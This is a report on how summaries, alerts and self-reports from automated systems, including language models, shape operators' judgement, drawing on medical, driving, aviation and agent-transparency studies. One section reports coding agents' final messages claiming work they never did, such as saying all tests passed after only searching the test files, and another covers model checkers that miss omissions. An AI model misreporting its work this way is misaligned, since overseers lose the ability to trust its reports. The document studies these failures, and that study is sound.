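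None of these studies compared a log with linked facts after weeks of use. The linked facts might stay effective longer than the log, because they give people something new to read with each request. People might also learn to ignore them, like any other text above a button. Hossain and colleagues call for experiments that vary how common violations are. Such an experiment would need about 500 people per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the same 7.9-point difference if each person saw only one unsafe request among 100 legitimate ones.

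## What happens when the summary itself is wrong?

Every statement on the linked-facts screen was true, because the software built the screen from an accurate record of the agent's tool calls. But operators now often read text that a language model wrote, whether in an SBAR message, the first layer of a display or an agent's report on its own work. A clear layout does not correct the model's mistakes and may make them more convincing.

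### Omissions, inventions and wrong interpretations

A summary can omit a fact the reader needs, include one that isn't in the record, or give a wrong interpretation of the facts. The SBAR message about Mr Lind omitted the 50 seconds when his sensor lost its signal. If the software had added a temperature that nobody took, the message would have contained a made-up fact. "He is losing blood" would be a wrong interpretation if the sensor had slipped.

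A nurse who doubts the temperature in the summary can look it up in the record, and she can compare the diagnosis with the readings. But if the summary leaves out information about the sensor, she has to think of the sensor herself, because nothing on the screen prompts her to.

This is a good reason to expect readers to miss omissions more often than other errors, but the evidence from human readers is mixed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed notes with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as factual errors. However, those physicians were looking for mistakes, while a nurse who opens an alert is trying to work out what to do.

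Summaries can also lose uncertainty. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the clinician-written note recorded a definite diagnosis. A model that later summarises the note has no record of the doctor's uncertainty. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) examines this summarising step. The researchers planted unsupported diagnoses in patient records and classified whether a model's summary presented each one as confirmed, mentioned it as possible or dropped it.

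### How often do summaries contain errors?

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models, the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. Each model summarised doctors' notes on 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, with instructions not to add anything. Two emergency doctors in training compared every summary with the original note.

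| Summaries with | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| At least one invention | 64% | 42% |
| At least one relevant omission | 50% | 47% |
| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

The study counted anything that contradicted the note as an inaccuracy, including misread facts and wrong interpretations. GPT-4 made far fewer of these errors than the earlier model but left out relevant information almost as often. Its summaries were also shorter, with a median of 235 words compared with 370.

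The figure for inventions is too high for a normal hospital system, which would see the full text of the notes. Identifying details had been removed from these notes, and 15 of GPT-4's 48 inventions were guesses at the missing words. But another 11 were details of specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged, and redaction doesn't explain those.

GPT-4's omissions included a heart murmur, a scan result and a concern about a drug overdose. A senior emergency physician rated how much harm each error could do, and the average was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7, but three errors had the potential for permanent harm. Two of these were omissions, including a failure to mention that staff had activated the hospital's stroke protocol. In the third, GPT-4 filled in a redacted passage with a probable stroke, although the patient had a migraine. The study excluded long notes and admitted patients, so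 the models had relatively easy material.

Results for newer products are better but not reassuring. Fox and colleagues report a 2026 census of three commercial AI scribes, which draft medical notes from recorded consultations. Of 565 notes, 31% contained at least one failure the researchers could verify (95% interval 27% to 36%). Two of the three products described a physical examination in notes on telephone calls. The census counted errors more strictly than the 2025 study and covered a different task, so comparing their figures doesn't show how much models have improved. In three earlier human audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in scribes' notes.

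Notes written by people are also imperfect. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The larger of the two collections averaged 10.7 per note. Some of these discrepancies probably came from sensible decisions to be brief, but an operator who rejects machine summaries may not get a complete summary from a colleague either.

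### An average temperature that was not in the record

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in daily use at three Taiwanese hospitals. When a nurse selects a patient, the software collects the records, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafts a handover document, and the nurse edits and confirms it. The average time per patient fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift.

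During development, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that did not appear in the record. The developers rewrote the prompts to forbid new values and required a nurse to confirm each document. They considered the remaining risk clinically unacceptable, so they stopped using the model to structure vital signs and now display the readings directly. Even a correct average can hide how high a fever went, since temperatures of 36.8 °C and 39.2 °C average 38.0 °C.

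The model still drafts the recommendations, which the old form left blank for the nurse to fill in. The developers told the model to avoid inferences in every section, but in the prompt for this section they also told it to give comprehensive care recommendations based on the data, which requires inference.

Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. The researchers did not record whether these edits corrected errors, added facts or only changed the wording. The edit rate also doesn't measure mistakes in the drafts that nurses left alone. One hospital's counts of edited documents are identical in October and November for all three shifts, so someone may have copied a column by mistake.

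The published review times also don't show how carefully nurses checked the drafts. In every hospital, shift and month, the model's drafting takes about 13% of the total time and the nurse's review takes the rest. Real timings would vary more, so the split is probably an estimate.

### What models miss in a spoken handover

A program that turns a conversation into an SBAR message has to recognise what the speakers said and how sure they were. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* (Conway, Hada and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, the smaller GPT-5-nano and MedGemma 27B, an open medical model. Two nurses labelled 203 artificial handover transcripts. The researchers used three quarters to improve the prompts and the rest, about 50, to test the models.

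They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's labels that were right) with recall (the share of the nurses' labels that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. The table also gives the nurses' agreement with each other as Cohen's κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

| Task | GPT-5.2 (F1) | Agreement between nurses (κ) |
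| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect which checklist topics came up | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Sort passages into the SBAR parts | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Find statements that the speaker did not know something | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Find any kind of uncertain wording | 0.41 | 0.12 |

The smaller models scored fairly close on the checklist, at 0.81 for GPT-5-nano and 0.76 for MedGemma. All three could usually recognise "I don't know his allergies". Softer doubts, such as "I think ENT reviewed him", were much harder to detect, and a program that misses the "I think" could report the specialist's review as fact. But the nurses barely agreed on what counted as uncertain, so the low score partly reflects a vague task.

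Conway and colleagues worry more about false ticks on the checklist than missing ones, because a false tick suggests that somebody has already covered the topic, while a missing one leads to an unnecessary question. The published rates imply that GPT-5.2 ticked "critical actions required" five times in the test and was right once. So few examples from one topic prove little, but errors on this topic matter. The transcripts were also cleaner than real conversations, and GPT-5 had written about half of them.

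### When an agent reports on its own work

Coding agents usually finish with a message about what they have done. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares the agent's announced plan, the log of its tool calls and its final message in 5,851 real sessions. The agent writes the plan and the message, but separate software records the log.

On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the logged actions. This figure is low largely because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims, which can cover no more than 7% of those actions, even if one claim is "I updated all the test files". Any useful report leaves out most steps, and the percentage doesn't show whether the message left out the important ones.

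It is less certain how often the messages were false. A language model classified 35.3% of the claims as unsupported by the log, but when the researchers checked 99 of its classifications by hand, they agreed with only 56%. The model had classified 67% of the claims in this sample as supported, compared with 36% for the researchers. They regard the 35.3% as a lower bound and draw no conclusion from it. The sample came from claims that simple text matching could not settle, so its higher rate of unsupported claims doesn't apply to all claims.

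In one case, an agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files. The tests might have passed, but the agent had not run them. Another agent reported creating a request to merge code, but its log contained no such step.

The researchers also tested whether agents describe their plan instead of their work. They reduced each record to a sequence of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, then calculated

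drift = (share of the report's sequence found in the plan) − (share found in the log)

where the steps have to appear in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits two files but never runs the tests, and then reports all three planned steps. The plan contains the whole sequence and the log contains two thirds of it, so drift is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

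The 2,327 sessions with all three records had a median drift of zero, and 38.7% had positive drift. Drift rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. A report may be least informative when the agent departed from its plan, which is when the reader most needs to know what it did. Part of this correlation could come from the measures themselves, because a log with few types of action will match both the plan and the report badly. The researchers allowed for the length of the records, but that addresses only part of the problem.

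### Do people notice wrong advice?

Specialists can follow wrong advice even on tasks they do every day. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

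| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestion | Correct ratings with wrong suggestion | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

These losses probably overstate the harm, because correct suggestions may have improved the ratings in the middle column. A comparison with unaided radiologists would separate the two effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* has the same limitation. It reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in 2025, that compares doctors who received wrong recommendations with doctors who received error-free ones, rather than with doctors who had no AI. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, all trained to evaluate a model's output.

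*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline. According to the review, correct advice made a right decision ten times as likely, which must refer to the odds unless fewer than one in ten people were right unaided.

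Doctors do not always adopt a model's suggestions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well on its own. Some of the physicians must have ignored good answers or never obtained them. A warning could do harm if it made such doctors even more sceptical.

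The format of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats in radiology. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade-press account, radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. This is surprising, because seeing alternatives seems likely to make people doubt the suggestion. Perhaps a wrong diagnosis is more convincing when it appears to have been chosen over several others.

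### Assessment and Recommendation

In a machine-written SBAR message, the Assessment and Recommendation affect where the nurse looks next. If she reads that Mr Lind may be losing blood, she will probably examine his wound before his sensor. The Background may seem to confirm the diagnosis, because the same software chose which facts to include.

Most of the invented details in the emergency summaries were in the plan or in a section for other events, and omissions were most common among the examination findings. If machine-written SBAR messages follow the same pattern, the Recommendation may contain steps that nobody ordered, and the Assessment may rest on incomplete findings.

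It can still be worth including an Assessment that is sometimes wrong. Let *a* be the operators' accuracy without one, *r* their accuracy with a right one and *w* their accuracy with a wrong one. Including it raises average accuracy if

share of wrong assessments < (r − a) ÷ (r − w)

With invented values of 70% for *a*, 85% for *r* and 40% for *w*, the limit is 15/45, or one in three. If one assessment in ten is wrong, average accuracy rises from 70% to 80.5%. But in that tenth of cases, operators' accuracy falls from 70% to 40%, and these may be the unusual cases where the hospital most needs their judgement. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious.

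The German guidance on handovers reserves the Assessment for objective findings, which is a partial safeguard. Under Assessment, the software could report that the pressure reading dropped straight after a gap in the signal. It could then list both a bleed and a slipped sensor as possible causes under Recommendation, but this only helps if it detected the gap.

### Can another model check the summary?

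Companies often use a second language model to check the first one's work. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for such checkers on 500 pairs of medical notes, identical except for one error added to one note in each pair. They measured how often the checker gave the flawed note the lower score. Random guessing would score 0.5. The checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

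Different wording and repeated votes did not solve the problem. Results improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two versions of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct ones, so it is useful as an extra check but misses most omissions. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) used a Mistral model as the main evaluator of 103 summaries, so it is weak evidence that summaries are complete.

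A checker can also reject work that is correct. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied five language models as reviewers, and no people. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all the user's criteria or broke one of them. The reviewer saw excerpts from customer reviews, which always included the one that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of how it had checked the options and whether each excerpt carried the name of its restaurant. These are the combined results without names:

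| Assistant's account | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four short steps | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| One step for each criterion | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, plus a claim to have double-checked | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

With longer accounts, the models remained about as good at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, but they rejected recommendations on less evidence. Two Claude Opus models barely changed, while a Qwen model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%. Naming the restaurant on each excerpt cut the odds of a false rejection by about two thirds across all five models, although longer accounts still made three of them more ready to reject recommendations.

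People in the experiment with entrance-exam questions shifted in the opposite direction. When they saw a model's reasoning, they needed more evidence before they called its answer wrong. A designer therefore can't test a trace on language models to predict how human operators will react to it. Also, the decisive evidence was always on the screen in the restaurant experiment, so the experiment doesn't show that models can find an error when that evidence is missing.

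### Do the proposed remedies work?

Links to the source let readers check a statement, so they should help most against invented statements. But readers have to follow the links, and users of the cited summary in the Magentic-UI experiments still recognised only 52% of wrong answers. Facts that the summary omits also have no link to follow. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking claims such as "all tests pass" when the log contains no step that verified them, which would let readers see the problem without clicking anything.

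Designers can make some gaps visible by giving each topic a fixed place. The Taiwanese prompts, for example, require the model to write that no surgical records are available instead of skipping the section. Conway and colleagues propose a list headed "Items to check" for topics the software did not detect in a handover, but they have not tested it with clinicians.

*CARE* (2026) did test visible warnings, but with only three clinicians, who reviewed machine-written medical summaries. For a random selection of documents, the software highlighted source sentences that the summary might have left out and summary sentences that might be invented. All three clinicians marked more of the true omissions themselves when they had these flags. The study's measure of total coverage favours the tool, because it counts an omission as found if the software flagged it, even if the clinician did nothing.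 With the flags, clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the invented sentences and left the rest in.

Copying values from the record prevents a model from inventing them, provided the software copies the right field. The Taiwanese team made this change for vital signs but did not publish error rates from before and after. Errors fell in the Chinese children's department that filled in SBAR notes from hospital records, but the department changed several other things at the same time. Copying also doesn't ensure that the summary includes everything the nurse needs. A blood pressure of 88/52 can match the record exactly and still mislead a nurse who doesn't know about the sensor.

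Asking for the operator's own judgement first could plausibly help, but the evidence for it is less direct. The nurse could enter what she thinks is wrong before the Assessment appears, so that she has something to compare it with. Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment didn't test this, because the people who explored the evidence without a recommendation never saw one afterwards. People who commit to a wrong answer may also reject a correct one. Users of the plain mood gauge judged its accuracy almost entirely by whether it agreed with them.

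Another approach is to show operators how reliable the advice is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, 72 physicians judged six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, and one group of physicians also received cues about the model's accuracy and confidence. A confidence cue can only help if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Among the restaurant reviewers, the Qwen model's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so its confidence gave almost no warning of errors. For Google's Gemma model, the figures were 75.6 and 91.3, a large enough difference for an operator to use.

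## How do time pressure and the task change which format works?

Checking a summary against its source takes time, and some operators have almost none. People read English at roughly 240 words a minute, so a nurse needs about 16 seconds to read the SBAR message about Mr Lind. A driver who has seven seconds to avoid an obstacle could read at most 28 words, and would have to look away from the road to do so. An operator with ten minutes can read several pages and look up some of the underlying data. An operator with an afternoon can open every file and repeat doubtful steps, although many of the people who tested Microsoft's research agent still looked mainly at its final answer.

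### Seconds: taking back control of a car

Some cars can drive themselves on suitable roads while the driver does something else. When the automation reaches its limits, the car issues a takeover request, usually a light, sound or vibration, and the driver has to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. The review cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

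Drivers also get very different amounts of time to take over. In the simulator study *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, people could sleep during the drive. When they had to take over, the car raised the backrest, showed a red steering wheel with the words "Please take over!", and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. In tests of two real cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that some requests came only about half a second before the car left its lane. Changing the words or symbols could not make up for a request that late.

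*Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) tested what a takeover request should contain by putting 40 people in a driving simulator at 60 mph. A construction zone blocked the middle lane a few seconds ahead, and drivers had to brake, then steer around it without hitting cars following in the lanes on either side. Half of them wore earplugs and headphones to simulate hearing loss, which made no significant difference.

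Every driver received three kinds of request. A plain alert was a red circle. An instruction was a green arrow pointing to the safer lane. Information was a red car coming up on one side, which left the driver to work out that the other lane was safer. Matching vibration patterns in the seat sometimes replaced the symbol and sometimes accompanied it.

| Request | Average reaction time | Peak acceleration, with symbol and vibration together |
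| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain alert | 1.45 seconds | 9.1 m/s² |
| Instruction | 1.61 seconds | 8.1 m/s² |
| Information about traffic | 1.58 seconds | 7.6 m/s² |

Reaction time ended when the driver first pressed the brake or moved the wheel. Peak acceleration combines braking, speeding up and sideways movement, so a high value means an abrupt manoeuvre.

Drivers reacted fastest to the plain alert, but only by about 0.15 seconds, or four metres at 60 mph. Because they had been told to brake before steering, they could brake before they knew where to go. The kind of request made no significant overall difference to how soon they began to steer. With both the symbol and the vibration, they manoeuvred most abruptly after the plain alert and most smoothly after the information, perhaps because the information helped them plan.

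How the request reached the driver mattered more than what it contained. Drivers began to steer 0.38 seconds sooner with the symbol and vibration together than with the symbol alone, a difference of ten metres travelled at that speed. They were slowest, at 2.94 seconds, when the instruction came only as a vibration, presumably because they had to translate an unfamiliar pattern into a direction.

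Chu and colleagues do not report whether drivers chose the safe lane, although helping them do so is the main reason to tell them about traffic. Every request in the experiment was also genuine, so nobody had to judge whether to believe it. The two earlier experiments that the researchers cite had conflicting results on whether people respond faster to instructions or to information, and the differences in each were only marginal.

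Even one extra fact can slow a driver's first reaction, so drivers need most of their context before the takeover request. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness were quicker to look back at the road and switch off the automation. A car could support that awareness by showing nearby traffic throughout the journey, but a driver who is asleep or watching a film won't see it.

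### Minutes: the warnings on Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on an Airbus A380 burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments tore through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires. All 469 people on board survived without reported injuries. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) includes a detailed reconstruction of what the crew saw on their screens.

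The A380's warning system, ECAM, is much better organised than the alarm panel at Three Mile Island. It ranks faults by their consequences. Red warnings come with a sound and need an immediate response; amber ones have a different sound or none. ECAM shows the most important fault first, with a checklist for dealing with it. If a more serious fault occurs, its procedure replaces the one on the screen. During take-off and other critical phases, ECAM holds back many messages that could distract the pilots.

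Each message therefore gives a problem and a recommended action, rather like a short SBAR message. But the pilots had to deal with many of them. The ATSB lists 17 kinds of warning that the crew recalled, several of which covered more than one message. The trade outlet World of Aviation mentions reports elsewhere of over 50 warnings.

The crew told air traffic control they would need about 30 minutes to work through the messages, but the initial procedures took about 50 minutes, according to the ATSB. For each procedure, a pilot read every line aloud, carried it out and marked it as complete, and both pilots had to identify some switches before either touched them. If there were 50 procedures, the crew had an average of one minute for each, but the data show that the fuel page was on the screen for eight minutes at one point.

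| Time since the first warning | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 9 minutes | The crew opened the engine page to check whether the warnings made sense |
| 17 minutes | The aircraft entered a holding pattern near the airport |
| 36 minutes | The crew reached the end of the list of messages and saw a status page |
| 44 minutes | They started a backup power unit, then went through the aircraft's systems |
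| 73 minutes | They had completed all required actions and had begun to understand the overall effect of the damage |
| 106 minutes | The aircraft landed |

Airbus told the ATSB that each message matched an actual condition on the aircraft. Some were still of little use, such as a recurring message about low oil in an engine the crew had already shut down. One procedure also reset the fuel computer, which brought back fuel procedures the crew had already completed.

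ECAM ranked these messages by urgency, but the crew also needed to know how the faults were related and what still worked. The status page summarized the failed systems and their consequences, but ECAM displayed it only after the crew had dealt with the list. This is the reverse of progressive disclosure, where the overview comes first. The order makes sense when an engine is on fire, because the pilots should put out the fire before they check the brakes. It also works when there are only one or two faults, because the overview comes soon enough, but this crew had dozens and had to work for 36 minutes before they got it.

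### How the crew regained an overall picture

The pilots first gave themselves more time, which a driver with seven seconds cannot do. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the pilots stayed within 30 nautical miles of the airport, left the autopilot on and kept reviewing whether to continue holding. The captain flew while the first officer worked through the procedures.

The crew also compared the warnings with other evidence. One warning concerned the yellow hydraulic system, which is powered by the two engines on the right, although the damage appeared to be on the left. They wondered whether ECAM was faulty, so they opened the engine and hydraulic pages and discussed what they saw. They concluded that ECAM was probably working and carried on. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing. A pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out the entertainment system's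 tail camera picture, which showed fuel leaking.

This evidence affected how the pilots used the procedures. After seeing the fuel warnings, they decided not to transfer any more fuel between tanks because they didn't know whether the fuel system was intact. After finishing the list, they spent seven minutes on the status page and then opened pages for individual systems to establish what was damaged and what they could still use, in effect turning a list of faults into a list of working systems.

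Finally, the crew tested their understanding of the aircraft's condition. The extra pilots used a computer program to calculate the landing distance from the aircraft's weight and faults. Their first attempt produced no answer because they had entered the maximum landing weight and nine faults, and the program added a safety margin for each fault. With the true weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, the program added the margin only once and calculated that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres to spare. The captain also switched off the autopilot to check how the aircraft handled, and repeated such checks as the crew prepared it for landing. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres before the end of the runway.

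The flight shows that enough messages can overload trained people even when each one is clear and correct, but one successful flight can't show that a different display would have saved time. The crew included two check captains as well as the usual pilots. The ATSB thought a smaller crew would probably have responded in much the same way but might have taken longer. The voice recorder kept only the last two hours, so investigators had to reconstruct the sequence from other data and the pilots' memories.

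The investigators had a different task and far more time. They took 966 days, according to QF32 (2013), the website for a book about the flight. They traced the accident to a crack in an oil pipe whose wall was too thin. This finding was essential for protecting other aircraft, but it would not have helped the pilots decide how to land theirs.

### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

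A pilot can look at a wing, but people who supervise robots or drones often depend on what the machine reports about itself. Researchers call this agent transparency. Many of them use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory with three levels, which correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection:

- Level 1 is what the system is doing, including its state and goals.
- Level 2 adds why it is doing this.
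- Level 3 adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

For example, a display for a robot that accompanies soldiers might show its low battery and destination at the first level, its reason for choosing the route (to save time) at the second, and the delay it predicts at the third. All three levels describe the situation as the robot perceives it. If it has mistaken a river for a road, the operator may fully understand its plan and still not see the danger.

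*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), the most thorough review of such displays, covers 17 experiments from fields where safety matters, about half of them on military operations. The experiments' results depended on what participants had to do.

| Task | Experiments | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
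| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respond to a system's proposals | 6 | Better decisions in several experiments, mixed results for speed | Measured once, with conflicting results | No change |
| Supervise a system and step in | 5 | Usually better | Better or unchanged | Usually lower, but higher in one experiment |
| Only watch a system | 6 | Hardly measured | Usually unchanged | No clear pattern |

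Some experiments with proposals used a military planning task in which a program suggested how to defend a base with unmanned land, sea and air vehicles. In a design based on the three levels, the lowest showed only the basic plan, the next gave the reasons for it, and the highest added predictions and uncertainties. In three of the experiments with proposals, greater transparency helped people both accept more good suggestions and reject more bad ones.

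The improvements are encouraging because people did not usually find the extra information more tiring. But every experiment in the review compared less information with more, so the results are about which facts to show, not how to arrange them. The results also varied with how situation awareness was measured. In one experiment, participants did better on factual questions asked during the task but did not rate their own awareness higher.

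Three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators suggest that where information appears also matters. In the first two, the displays showed the automation's activity beside the relevant equipment, and some versions also announced its actions aloud. Operators responded faster, noticed more problems and found the work less complex. In the third, a program ran much of the plant, and separate screens showed its past and current activities. Operators did not report better awareness, and they became worse at noticing when the plant departed from normal.

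Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not follow both the plant and the program, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. This is plausible, but the third experiment also used a different kind of automation, so we can't tell whether moving the information caused the change.

Some of the same researchers have since studied shipping. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from a system that plans how to avoid collisions and running aground. Testing navigators matters because many of the older experiments used students or members of the public. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in such a system affected situation awareness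 and task performance but not workload.

### Acting, diagnosing and checking

Time limits how much an operator can read, and the task determines which facts are worth reading. The task may be to act on a known problem, diagnose an unknown one or check finished work.

| Task | What the operator has to decide | Facts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting on a known problem | What to do, and how soon | The problem, the time left, the recommended action, and anything that would make it dangerous |
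| Diagnosing an unknown problem | What could explain the signs | Readings over time, how they relate, what is normal, what is missing, and whether the sensors work |
| Checking finished work | Whether the result is correct and complete | The original request, evidence for each claim, assumptions, and anything the system could not find or did not do |

The same fact can be decisive for one task and useless for another. If a doctor has confirmed that Mr Lind is bleeding, the nurse needs to know which treatment to start and whether he takes a drug that slows clotting. The 50-second gap in his sensor signal no longer matters. But if nobody knows why his pressure reading fell, that gap may be the most important entry in the log. A manager who reviews the case in the morning needs to know what the monitor reported, when the nurse arrived and what she measured by hand.

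Short instructions suit people acting on a known problem, because somebody has already diagnosed it. The green arrow in the simulator worked this way, since the computer had identified the safer lane. With such a display, the driver's safety depends on the computer being right. A picture of the approaching car at least gives the driver something to compare with the mirror.

Operators don't always know which task they face. The crew at Three Mile Island acted as if the problem were familiar when they should still have been looking for the cause. On flight 32, each warning covered one fault as a known problem, but the combination was new to everyone. A display that offers only actions can therefore encourage people to stop diagnosing too early. People can also diagnose for too long, and a driver who tries to find out why the automation failed may hit the obstacle.

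Someone checking a result, unlike someone diagnosing a failure, doesn't know whether anything is wrong. This may partly explain why VibeTrace's diagram helped people find a particular step far more than Magentic-UI's layered interface helped people judge a finished answer.

An approval request combines two of these tasks. The person has to check the agent's work so far and then act on it, so the screen needs the facts for both.

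### What changes with expertise

Experts know what normally goes together, so they can notice when something doesn't fit. The Qantas pilots doubted the hydraulic warning because they knew which engines powered the system. Someone without that knowledge would have followed the procedure. The warning was right, so the pilots' doubt slowed them down, but it was sensible to check. They could settle the question because they had the engine and hydraulic pages as well as a list of instructions.

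Experienced operators can still face problems they haven't seen before. The five pilots had more than 72,000 flying hours between them, but according to the ATSB, theirs was the first failure of this kind in the latest generation of engines. They had to read unfamiliar combinations of faults slowly. A display that leaves out explanations because its users are experts may therefore fail them in the rare cases that are new to them.

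There is little direct evidence that beginners need more interpretation and experts need quicker access to the readings, although this would be reasonable to expect. The neonatal experiment was too small to settle it. In the transparency review, 12 of the 17 experiments used people without specialist knowledge, and two of the four that counted as using experts tested ordinary drivers.

Explanations can also make experts check less. In one experiment in the review, airline pilots evaluated a program's plans for diverting aircraft that could not land at their planned destination. The pilots did less to verify the plans when the program showed more of its reasoning. This saves time if the reasoning is sound and the pilots can judge it quickly. But wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, so designers can't assume that an expert who checks less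 has already noticed everything important.
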